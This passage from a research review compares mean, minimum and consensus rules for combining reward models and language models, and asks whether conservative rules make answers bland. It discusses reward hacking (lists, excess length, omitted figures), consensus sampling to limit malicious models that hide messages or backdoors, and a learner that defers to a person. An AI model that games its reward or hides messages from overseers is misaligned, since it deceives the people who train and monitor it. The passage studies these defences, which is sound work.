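With best-of-*n* sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean score eventually led to overoptimization, whereas using the lowest score or a variance penalty did not. The three methods differed much less in their win rates. In the noisy setting with 44-million-parameter reward models, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the lowest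 score and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

During PPO training with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model was trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. The penalty therefore kept the language model to answers the reward models agreed on, as intended.

Coste and colleagues measured the gold score, the distance from the starting model and the share of wins, none of which shows whether those answers were bland or repetitive. They also printed some sample answers, in which the conservative methods weren't consistently blander. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the model with worst-case scoring and best-of-*n* sampling gave a weak one, a giant server room. With a variance penalty, the model chose a stack of pancakes. A single reward model with PPO produced a long, repetitive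 passage that kept declaring the cloud to be the future of technology. One sample per method proves little, but this passage suggests that overoptimized text can be blander than text from conservative methods.

The samples don't suggest that conservative scoring leads to hedging either. On a question about the airport nearest to Seattle, the ensemble methods gave distances from 10.7 to 70 miles, with no caveat stronger than "approximately". The reward models may all have scored answers higher for including a precise-looking distance, whether or not the distance was correct.

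The design also makes disagreement look more like error than it often is. A single gold model defined quality, so any departure from its preference between two responses was a mistake. The members of each ensemble learned from the same labels, so their disagreements came from chance differences in training. If 60% of real raters preferred a safe joke and 40% a sharp one, all five reward models would learn roughly the same 60–40 split. Taking their lowest score would not protect the minority's preference or penalise it much. Ensembles whose members represent different groups of people raise other problems.

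Conservative scoring may also affect variety indirectly, through the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which hurt performance. When they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough. But a low weight turns a modest majority preference into near unanimity. An ensemble that lets developers relax the KL penalty could therefore reduce variety even if the ensemble had no bias towards generic text.

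### Where the lowest score does worse than the mean

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Some ensembles combined five reward models from different pretraining runs, while others combined five from the same run that differed only in fine-tuning.

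When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles of models from the same run, presumably because their members shared fewer mistakes.

The researchers tried using the minimum score and found it generally worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences were small, as the best-of-*n* results for ensembles of separately pretrained models show. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the starting model.

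| Task and size of reward models | Single reward model | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million parameters | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The lowest score did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem. With larger reward models, it did worse than the mean by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Hahami and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the information lost by taking the minimum. If four reward models rate an answer highly and a fifth rates it slightly lower, only the fifth score counts.

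*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) argues for using the minimum score rather than the mean, because the minimum deals better with uncertainty and is simpler to use. It applies the minimum to several scoring layers on top of one shared language model. This design takes little compute, but sharing most of the network makes the scoring layers more likely to share mistakes.

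These win rates can't show whether the answers became blander. The larger reward model that judged the answers was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may overrate the same kinds of text. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated some comparisons with a separate language model as judge, which revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A judge can also miss repetition across users, because it is given only one answer to each prompt and can't compare it with the answers other users get.

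### Preferences that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that spread during reinforcement learning despite the ensemble. They found several:

- Assistant replies in list format rose to about 50% of outputs, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had that format, whether raters had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original posts.
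- News summaries that the researchers had tuned for factual consistency got shorter and, as described earlier, contained fewer numbers.

These results show that an ensemble can leave a model with formulaic or unspecific answers, but they don't show that agreement caused this. Individual reward models had similar effects, and the ensemble curves used the mean score. The researchers published no matching curves for the lowest score.

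A minimum couldn't have removed a preference that every member shared equally. Suppose each reward model adds a bonus *b* to any answer in list format. The lowest score then rises by exactly *b* as well:

min(*r*₁ + *b*, …, *r*ₖ + *b*) = min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ) + *b*

The mean rises by the same amount, so lists gain as much under either rule. Even a small bonus can make lists much more common. If the reference model wrote lists 8% of the time and β were 0.05, the value used for the list experiment, a shared bonus of 0.12 points would raise the share of lists to 50% in the best solution.

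Taking the lowest score can help if the reward models give different bonuses. Lists rose to about 50% of outputs with three of the five individual reward models, which suggests that the other two rewarded them less. Taking the lowest score could have limited lists on prompts where one of those two gave it. It would have been less useful for the news summaries, because all five reward models led to shorter text with fewer numbers.

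There, leaving out figures was a safe way to earn a high score from any reward model that checks only for factual errors. An agreement rule does select bland text in this case, because every model in the ensemble makes the same narrow check and vague text passes it. Adding a model that rewards specific information would help, as long as its score could be the lowest, but adding more models of the same kind wouldn't.

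Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limits of ensembles more generally. They split each reward model's error into a part that all members share and a part that is its own. If *J* reward models have errors of equal size, and ρ is the average correlation between them, then averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent reward models would:

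effective number of reward models = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

Five reward models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent models. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores alone, however many models there are. If all of them give generic answers an extra 0.2 points, the scores look the same as they would if generic answers really were 0.2 points better. Finding out which is true takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as ratings from a new group of people or an automatic check of the answers.

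They also compared the lowest score with the mean on 120 school mathematics problems. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each problem, and each rule picked one attempt. Using the lowest score gave a correct attempt for 13 problems and using the mean gave one for 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better rule could have found more, since 41% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. But the language model was so weak that only 3% of its attempts were correct, and answers to school mathematics problems can't differ much in how bland they are.

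### Pessimism without an ensemble

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into a single reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly sample answers that it scores highly. They then retrain it to score those answers lower, relative to answers from a reference model, while still predicting the human preferences in its training data. The high scores that remain are mostly those that the data support.

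This let them drop the KL penalty. They trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had another language model compare its summaries with ones written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
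| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model almost destroyed the quality of the summaries, but quality held up with the pessimistic reward model, even though the language model had moved very far from its starting point. Pessimism therefore doesn't have to keep a model close to its original outputs. Xu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is itself too pessimistic, because it rules out good answers for being unlike the reference model's.

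Removing the penalty risks reducing variety, though. Slocum and colleagues showed that the KL penalty contains the only term in the usual objective that rewards varied output. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if its lead is slight. A divergence of 114 could come from unusual summaries, a lack of variety, or both. We can't tell which from the win rate, because a model that always gave the same excellent summary of each post would have a high win rate.

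### Ignoring disputed answers

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, removed disputed answers from training instead of giving them a low score. The model in training wrote eight answers to each prompt, and two other language models acted as judges, rating each answer against a list of criteria on a five-point scale. The model in training learned from how each answer's reward compared with the group's average. If the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than a set threshold, the researchers replaced its reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers, so that answer had no influence on training.

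In the worked example above, the reward models' scores for the bold answer differ by 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude it, and since the generic answers all have the same score, the bold answer would keep its original 50% share, compared with 18% under the lowest score. Disagreement alone would not reduce that share, but in real training the share could still fall if the model learned to favour some of the undisputed answers.

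On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed marking criteria, the best single judge led to a score of 0.339. Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, and ignoring disputed answers raised this to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges when the researchers also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the improvement over single judges was too small to rule out chance.

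The method was sensitive to the threshold. In a smaller test on HealthBench, the score was 0.314 with no answers excluded, 0.273 with 2% excluded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. It seems odd that excluding 2% hurt while excluding 5% helped. Part of this may be due to random differences between training runs, which the reported error margins don't cover because they reflect only the choice of test questions.

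Shared preferences caused trouble here too. Several judges, used alone, rewarded very long answers. With one of them, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training. Two judges that both reward length will not disagree about a long answer, so the filter would let it through. A direct penalty on length worked better, and with one judge it more than halved the average length without lowering the score.

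Ignoring disagreements between judges also gives up some of the safety that motivates agreement rules. Liu and colleagues note that their filter could exclude cases where one judge correctly gives a low score to a dangerous answer and the other misses the danger. Worst-case scoring would use that low score to discourage the answer. But if one judge's low score is enough to stop a harmful answer, it can also stop an unusual one, unless the decision takes into account the reason for the score.

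### From the lowest reward to the lowest probability

Pooling rewards and pooling probabilities can be equivalent. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) divide the preference data into parts and train a separate language model on each with a variant of DPO. Each model has an implicit reward for every answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. If all the models start from the same reference model and these constants are removed, an answer's lowest implicit reward comes from the model that gives it the lowest probability.

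The constants matter a great deal. Suppose three language models had each been trained on a different reward model from the worked example. Two would give the bold answer 88% of the time and the third 18%, so the lowest probabilities are 18% for the bold answer and 12% for the generic one. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives the bold answer 60%, compared with 18% when using the lowest reward. Both calculations take a minimum over the same three preferences, but each probability depends on how that model rates the other answers, while the rewards are on a scale common to all three models. Barla and colleagues estimate a correction for each model and prompt to make the two results match.

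In their tests, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the ensemble improved and kept its gains. Its answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, ahead of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. Two or three ensemble members were enough. For the Mistral model and another of similar size, adding more made the results worse, because each member then had less data to learn from. These win rates show that taking a minimum can improve answers, but they don't measure how varied the answers were.

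### The missing comparison between minimum and mean

Measuring how much blandness worst-case scoring adds requires comparing it with mean scoring under the same conditions. A limited search found no experiment that compares the diversity of answers under the two rules at equal reward or equal KL divergence. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) tracks diversity during training, but in an ensemble of language models that solve mathematics problems and reward themselves. Training them on separate parts of the data made their solutions more varied, and larger ensembles were more diverse. These results concern differences between the ensemble's members, and the study doesn't compare diversity under minimum and mean scoring.

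Matching the conditions is essential because conservative scoring can change how far a model moves from the reference model. If the reward models disagree about most unfamiliar answers, using the lowest score weakens the incentive to move away from the reference model, which is usually more varied than a tuned one. The output might then be more diverse only because the model had learned less. Without matched conditions, a developer could attribute a gain in diversity to the rule when it came from weak training, or a loss when it came from a lower KL penalty.

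Best-of-*n* sampling is a simple way to run the test. A researcher could draw 64 answers to an open-ended prompt, select one by the mean score and one by the lowest score, and repeat this many times. Both selections would come from the same answers, so differences in training could not affect the comparison. The standard limit on how far best-of-*n* sampling can move from the original model depends only on *n*, and for 64 answers it is about 3.2 nats under either rule. The researcher could then count the distinct ideas among the selected answers and check how specific they are. Eisenstein and colleagues have released the 15 pretrained models behind their reward models, so much of the compute-heavy work is already done.

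## Sampling only what several models would say

Taking the lowest probability across models penalizes unusual answers more than taking the lowest reward does. The lowest-probability method comes from copyright research, where the aim is to remove text that only one model would produce.

### Removing what only one model has memorised

A language model that has seen a novel in training may repeat passages from it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a way to prevent this without discarding the novel. Developers split the training data into two parts, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and train a separate model on each part. Whichever novel a user asks about, one of the two models has never seen it and would almost never reproduce it by chance. The combined system then uses the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

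new probability = min(*q*₁, *q*₂) / *Z*

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two models' probabilities of giving a particular answer, and *Z* is their overlap, the smaller of the two probabilities summed over all answers. Dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The overlap also determines how strong the protection is. No answer can become more than 1/*Z* times as likely as it was under either model. With an overlap of 0.5, the system reproduces a novel at most twice as often as the model that never saw it, which is still almost never.

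Vyas and colleagues give the example of two models that each recite a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draw on the same range of answers. Taking the minimum removes both memorised texts and keeps everything else, which makes the output more varied. If the shared range consists of 100 equally likely answers, the effective number of answers rises from 20 for each model alone to 100 for the combined system.

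They tested a looser version of the rule on models that generate small pictures. The training data contained many copies of two extra pictures, which stood in for copyrighted works. A model trained on all the data generated each picture, and the system rejected it only if one of the two half-data models was less likely to generate it by a very large factor. The system rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures copied the two extras. Since the rule kept the other 96.5% of the original model's output, it can't have made the pictures much less varied.

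*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the formal condition for this protection and still let people obtain verbatim copies, either through many prompts or through a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't cover.

### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues adapted this approach to a harder problem, in which some of the models may be malicious and nobody knows which. If two models independently produce the same answer, it matters less that one of them may be malicious, because the other would have given that answer anyway. Long answers rarely match exactly, so consensus sampling compares probabilities instead. The developer has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, *R*. In each round, the system takes three steps:

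1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all *k*.

If the system rejects the answer, it starts another round. After *R* rejections, it abstains.

Suppose a developer has three models and assumes that two of them are safe. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.02, the two smallest average 0.15 and all three average 0.20, so the system accepts the answer 75% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.58, 0.01 and 0.01, it accepts the answer only 5% of the time.

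The value of *s* determines how many models must give an answer nonzero probability. With *s* at 1, the system uses the minimum, as in the copyright method, and any model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. With *s* equal to *k*, the system accepts everything. In between, an answer needs nonzero probability from at least *k* − *s* + 1 models, which is one more than the number that may be unsafe. With three models and *s* at 2, one model cannot block an answer that the other two can produce, but it can make that answer less common.

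The guarantee covers any set of outputs that someone might consider unsafe, so nobody has to define the set in advance:

chance of an unsafe output ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models

If the safest models produce harmful code once in a million answers, a system with ten rounds does so at most once in 100,000. Kalai and colleagues also show that with *R* rounds, an answer can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of a hidden message, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds.

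The chance of abstaining depends on *Z*, which now stands for the sum, over all answers, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities:

chance of abstaining = (1 − *Z*)^*R*

When *Z* is 0.5, the system abstains 50% of the time with one round, 6% with four and 0.1% with ten.

More rounds don't bring back lost variety, because the accepted answers follow the same distribution in every round. A system with 100 rounds answers more often than a system with one, but it gives the same mix of answers, and the upper limit on its risk is 100 times higher.

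Kalai and colleagues tried the method on image generation, with one source that produced images with hidden content. The system abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. It never returned an image with hidden content. The test covered only 30 prompts, so the true abstention rate with four rounds could be as high as 12%. The researchers did not measure how varied the images were.

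### Two examples with opposite effects

Taking the minimum can make answers less or more varied. Suppose two models each write a metaphor about time. Both choose a river 40% of the time, but otherwise one prefers a calligrapher and the other a glacier.

| System | River | Calligrapher | Glacier | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 55% | 5% | 1.22 bits | 2.3 |
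| Second model | 40% | 5% | 55% | 1.22 bits | 2.3 |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.57 bits | 3.0 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 bits | 1.9 |

The combined system gives the river as its answer four times out of five, although the river is neither model's most likely answer. Critics of agreement rules expect this result.

Now suppose that two models name the hero of a story, and each has a favourite name that it overuses.

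| System | Elara | Elias | Tomás | Wren | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |
| Second model | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 1.36 bits | 2.6 |
| Average of the two | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.72 bits | 3.3 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |

Here the combined system is as varied as it can be with four answers. In both examples, taking the minimum lowers the probability of whatever is peculiar to one model, which may be an original idea or a verbal habit. The rule uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the two.

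The effect on real systems therefore depends on what their models have in common. Models from different companies often give similar answers, and taking the minimum across models preserves any habit they share. In *Growing a Tail* (2024), six models gave 180 answers to a question about nineteenth-century figures and named only ten different people, even with no answers filtered out. An agreement rule would have had little variety to remove.

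The same study found that higher temperatures and prompts that ask for variety often made the pooled answers as varied as 30 people's replies on the social network X. But they also reduced the overlap between models, so a developer who used them with consensus sampling would get more varied proposals and more abstentions.

### Why the rule gives up a lone model's best answer

Consensus sampling can lose an answer because only one model was good enough to write it. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because that model could be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency adopted. They describe it as the option that looked most elegant and best designed at the time. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in it.

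They also prove that any other rule for combining the same probabilities either abstains more often or allows a higher worst-case risk. To keep answers that only one model would give, a system's designers have to trust that model.

The argument is weaker for a one-line metaphor than for a long program or an image, because one line has little room to hide anything. A developer could reasonably require agreement for code but not for poetry.

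A developer can also loosen the rule. Kalai and colleagues describe a version in which the system multiplies the acceptance probability by 2^*L*, up to a maximum of 1. In the metaphor example, the calligrapher and the glacier together make up 20% of answers under the strict rule. Their share rises to 33% with *L* at 1, 50% with *L* at 2 and 60% with *L* at 3, when the system accepts everything. Each increase of 1 in *L* doubles the limit on risk, so getting back all the variety of the average raises that limit eightfold.

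### Why long answers rarely overlap

Small differences between models add up over a long text. Suppose a text involves many choices between two equally good wordings, and one model picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40%. The two models' probability distributions overlap by 80% for a single choice, 37% for 20 independent choices, and 4% for 100.

The overlap declines more slowly if models are consistent. If each model made the choice once and then kept to it, the overlap would stay at 80% however long the text. Kalai and colleagues expect good language models to behave partly like this, for example by continuing with the punctuation style the text already uses. They still warn that the overlap may be exponentially small in the length of the answer.

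Vyas and colleagues measured overlap for single tokens, using pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of the same web data. The overlap was typically about 70% for models with 125 million parameters and 85% for models with 350 million. Taking the minimum for each token did not harm quality, and the combined system predicted real text slightly better than either model alone. But if each token multiplied the overlap by 0.85, the overlap for a 100-token answer would be about one in 11 million. This estimate is pessimistic because differences at separate tokens can cancel out.

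Overlap is easier to achieve when the form of the answer is fixed. Kalai and colleagues give yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications as examples. Consensus sampling is therefore most practical for tasks that leave little room for variety anyway.

Low overlap could also change which answers get through, because short stock replies are more likely than long answers to match word for word. Suppose two models each refuse a request 10% of the time, in the same words, and otherwise write long answers that overlap by 1%. The refusals contribute 0.1 to the total overlap, and the long answers contribute 1% of 0.9, or 0.009. Under the minimum rule, 92% of the replies that get through will be refusals.

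In this invented case, requiring agreement produces evasive replies even though both models usually give a full answer. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images and simulated distributions, not long text, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. The system would also abstain often, since it would reject 89% of proposals in each round. It could ask a person instead of staying silent.

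### Would more overlap standardise models?

Kalai and colleagues see low overlap as the next problem to solve. They mainly propose steering all the models towards a canonical distribution, a common set of probabilities for the answers to each prompt. The starting point could be a small model that developers trust not to hide anything. Larger models could give it short hints or check its finished answers. Developers could also train the larger models to stay close to the small one while meeting other standards, such as correctness.

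Two models can overlap highly whether their answers are varied or repetitive. If both choose evenly among the same 100 metaphors, they overlap completely, and taking the minimum of their probabilities keeps all 100. They also overlap completely if both always choose the river metaphor, so a developer who tracks only the abstention rate can't tell these cases apart. High overlap may also be easier to reach with repetitive answers, because preference tuning already concentrates answers on a few favourites.

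Even with a varied canonical distribution, people would benefit less from comparing several companies' models, since all the models would offer the same range of answers. The small model would also limit that range, because it would rarely produce an idea beyond its abilities unless a larger model suggested it. If the larger models suggested different ideas, the resulting answers might barely overlap.

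Standardisation could weaken the protection as well. Kalai and colleagues point out that models trained by different groups or methods are more likely to fail independently. Training them to behave alike could make them share mistakes, which an agreement rule would miss. The aim is therefore to have models that agree on ordinary answers but fail in different ways, and nobody has yet shown how to train such language models.

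Vyas and colleagues made their image models more alike in a way that may not narrow what each one produces. Such models turn random noise into pictures, and the researchers trained all of them with the same sequence of noise. The models then produced similar pictures when given the same noise. Different noise still led to different pictures, so each model could keep its range of pictures.

### Combining models one token at a time

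Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, avoid the overlap problem by combining two models at each token. Their method, CP-Fuse, makes the probability of the next token proportional to

*q*₁^α × *q*₂^β

and chooses new weights α and β at every step. If the text so far is much more likely under one model, that model may be reciting something it memorised, so CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other. It aims for a next token that will leave the whole text about equally likely under both models. If it can't achieve that balance, it takes the next token from the other model alone. It never has to abstain, because it can always choose some next token.

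CP-Fuse is milder than taking the minimum. In the two worked examples, where there is no earlier text to balance, it gives the models equal weight and takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. The river then makes up 55% of metaphors, compared with 80% under the minimum. The entropy is 1.45 bits for the metaphors and 1.85 bits for the heroes' names, in each case higher than for either model alone.

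To test the method, Abad and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 3,000 examples until the models could reproduce much of the material. In the 5% of story outputs with the longest copied passages, these passages averaged 1,316 characters with one model alone and 28 with CP-Fuse. For Python programs, the average fell from 1,470 to 70.

CP-Fuse did not lower quality. Another language model rated the fluency of new stories at 2.17 out of 5 with CP-Fuse, compared with 2.16 and 2.17 for the two original models. On one set of programming problems, CP-Fuse solved 47% on the first attempt, while the original models solved 42% and 43%. On two other sets, it did about as well as the original models.

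These scores don't show whether the stories became more alike. In the main tests, the system always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one possible story. Abad and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For mathematical abstracts with new titles, it was 1.61 with CP-Fuse, and 1.41 and 1.23 for the two models. A drift towards stock phrases would probably have lowered perplexity. But perplexity doesn't measure how much several answers to one prompt differ, and the researchers didn't measure that.

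CP-Fuse did worse when its two models had very different abilities. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) paired a small model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a much larger one that had memorised parts of copyrighted books. The paper compared several methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models.

| System | Confirmed claims in biographies | Fluency out of 5 |
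|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models trained on separate data, so this was not its intended use. The result is still a warning against building a canonical distribution around a small trusted model, since requiring close agreement with a weak model can lose much of what a stronger one has learned.

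Anchored Decoding gives the large model a budget for departing from the small one, measured by KL divergence. When the two models agree, the system saves the unused budget for later tokens. This could occasionally let an original phrase through, whereas taking the minimum of the models' probabilities would make every such phrase rare.

He and colleagues also found some evidence that memorised text uses more of the budget than new fiction does. The two models diverged more when the large one continued copyrighted books than when it answered recent story prompts from Reddit. A suitable budget might therefore restrict copying more than invention. But the comparison covers only the large model's typical stories, and its most original ones might diverge from the small model as much as memorised passages do.

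### Answering when the models disagree

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which replaces abstention with a fallback. The system keeps the answers it rejects. If it reaches the last round without accepting any, it shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the probabilities from the models that rate that answer most probable, then returns the answer with the highest total.

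In tests with a minority of simulated unsafe models, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time, while the new method never did. The share of all attempts that ended with an answer from a safe model rose from 20% to 83%. Much of that gain comes from counting abstentions as failures, since about 72% of the answers consensus sampling gave came from safe models. The improvement was clearer when the unsafe models colluded, with safe models supplying under 9% of consensus sampling's answers and 68% of the new method's.

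The tests did not measure variety, but the design suggests how the fallback would affect it. With one round, the system returns the first answer it draws, whether or not the models agree, so its output is as varied and as risky as that of a model picked at random. With many rounds, the fallback chooses the most probable answer on its shortlist. That answer will tend to be short and predictable, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

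How much this matters depends on the overlap, *Z*. The new method's risk limit includes an extra term, the fallback's own risk times (1 − *Z*)^*R*, which is the chance that the system needs the fallback. If models agree often, a few rounds make that chance negligible. But with *Z* at 0.001, as might happen with long answers, a system with ten rounds would use the fallback 99% of the time. The fallback's bias toward short, predictable text would then shape almost everything that users read.

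## Imitating a person by the lowest probability, and asking when unsure

When models disagree, a system can let a person decide instead of falling back on the most predictable answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such a system, called the imitator, which learns to act as a particular person, called the demonstrator, would. Like consensus sampling, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of several models gives an action, but it asks the demonstrator to choose where consensus sampling would abstain.

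### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of models, each of which is a complete guess about how the demonstrator behaves. Given everything that has happened so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible next action. Each model also has a weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight and the others lose it, according to Bayes' rule. At each step, the imitator does the following:

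1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
3. It adds up these lowest probabilities. If they come to 0.7, it acts on its own 70% of the time and asks the demonstrator to act the other 30%.

A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. The approach adapts *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), in which an agent maximises its expected reward under the worst of several models of the world.

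### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. The clients want variety, so each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. That gives 531,441 possible models of the agent.

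A client quits when the recommendations so far are over 100 times as likely under some other set of frequencies as under the client's own, so the example tests variety. A client who wants vegetarian options two times in three but gets them every time will quit within 12 recommendations. A client who always wants a Michelin star will quit after the first restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. It asked on about 1.5% of all steps but for roughly 4% of requests, since most steps involve no request.

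The model weights that Cohen and colleagues published for step 1,000 of one run show how this works. One client always wants a Michelin star and a photogenic setting, but wants vegetarian options two thirds of the time and local dishes a third of the time. The client should therefore get a restaurant with neither vegetarian options nor local dishes 22% of the time. The kept models' estimates of this figure range from 11% to 44%, and the imitator uses the lowest, so it chooses such a restaurant on its own 11% of the time. The table below shows the results of applying the same rule to the client's other options.

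| Type of restaurant | What the client wants | Imitator acting alone | Imitator plus the agent's answers | Lowest probabilities, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian options only | 44% | 11% | 39% | 30% |
| Vegetarian options and local dishes | 22% | 7% | 21% | 20% |
| Neither | 22% | 11% | 25% | 30% |
| Local dishes only | 11% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Asks the agent | – | 63% | – | – |

At this point, the imitator asks about this client 63% of the time. It asks this often because α is only 10⁻¹⁴, so it keeps even very unlikely models. It never chooses a restaurant without a star for this client on its own, because at least one of the kept models gives that choice a probability of zero.

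### Why asking keeps more variety than rescaling

A system could avoid asking by rescaling the lowest probabilities so that they add up to 100%, as in the last column. The client would then get vegetarian options 50% of the time instead of 67%. The imitator that asks provides them 60% of the time, counting the agent's answers. It also learns from each answer, so its later recommendations get closer to what the client wants. The rescaled system would keep making the same mistake because it never asks.

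The two methods are closely related. If *Z* is the sum of the lowest probabilities, then

final mix = *Z* × rescaled mix + (1 − *Z*) × demonstrator's mix

Asking therefore multiplies the distortion from rescaling by *Z*, which is 0.5 in the earlier example of two models that write metaphors about time. Suppose the demonstrator writes like the first model, choosing a river 40% of the time, a calligrapher 55% and a glacier 5%. Rescaling raises the river to 80% and gives an effective number of 1.9 answers. Asking raises the river only to 60%, keeps the calligrapher at 33%, and gives an effective number of 2.4, close to the demonstrator's 2.3.

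The river is still too common, so asking does not remove the bias completely. The distortion is greatest when the models partly agree. When they disagree about nearly everything, the person makes nearly every choice, and when they agree about nearly everything, the minimum is close to the person's own distribution.

The method of Barla and colleagues never asks anyone. As with rescaling, the probability that disagreement removes goes to the remaining answers.

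Asking also preserves variety only if the person's answers are varied. Some of the imitator's guarantees assume that the person behaves the same way whether or not the imitator is asking. A busy person who answers hundreds of queries with stock phrases would break that assumption, and the imitator would learn the stock phrases.

### What the theorems guarantee

All the guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. In principle, the list could include every computer program that produces behaviour, but no real system could work through it.

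If the true model starts with weight *w*, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/*w*. For example, if *w* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance is at most 0.1%. As long as the true model stays on the list, the imitator's probabilities converge on the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the imitator ends up doing the same, whereas preference tuning can make a model give the 60% answer almost every time.

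The chance of asking also falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that if we cube this chance at every step and add up the results, the expected total is finite, even over infinitely many steps. The imitator may never stop asking entirely, but it can't keep asking 10% of the time forever. Their limit on the total is extremely loose. In the restaurant example it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked only about 487 times.

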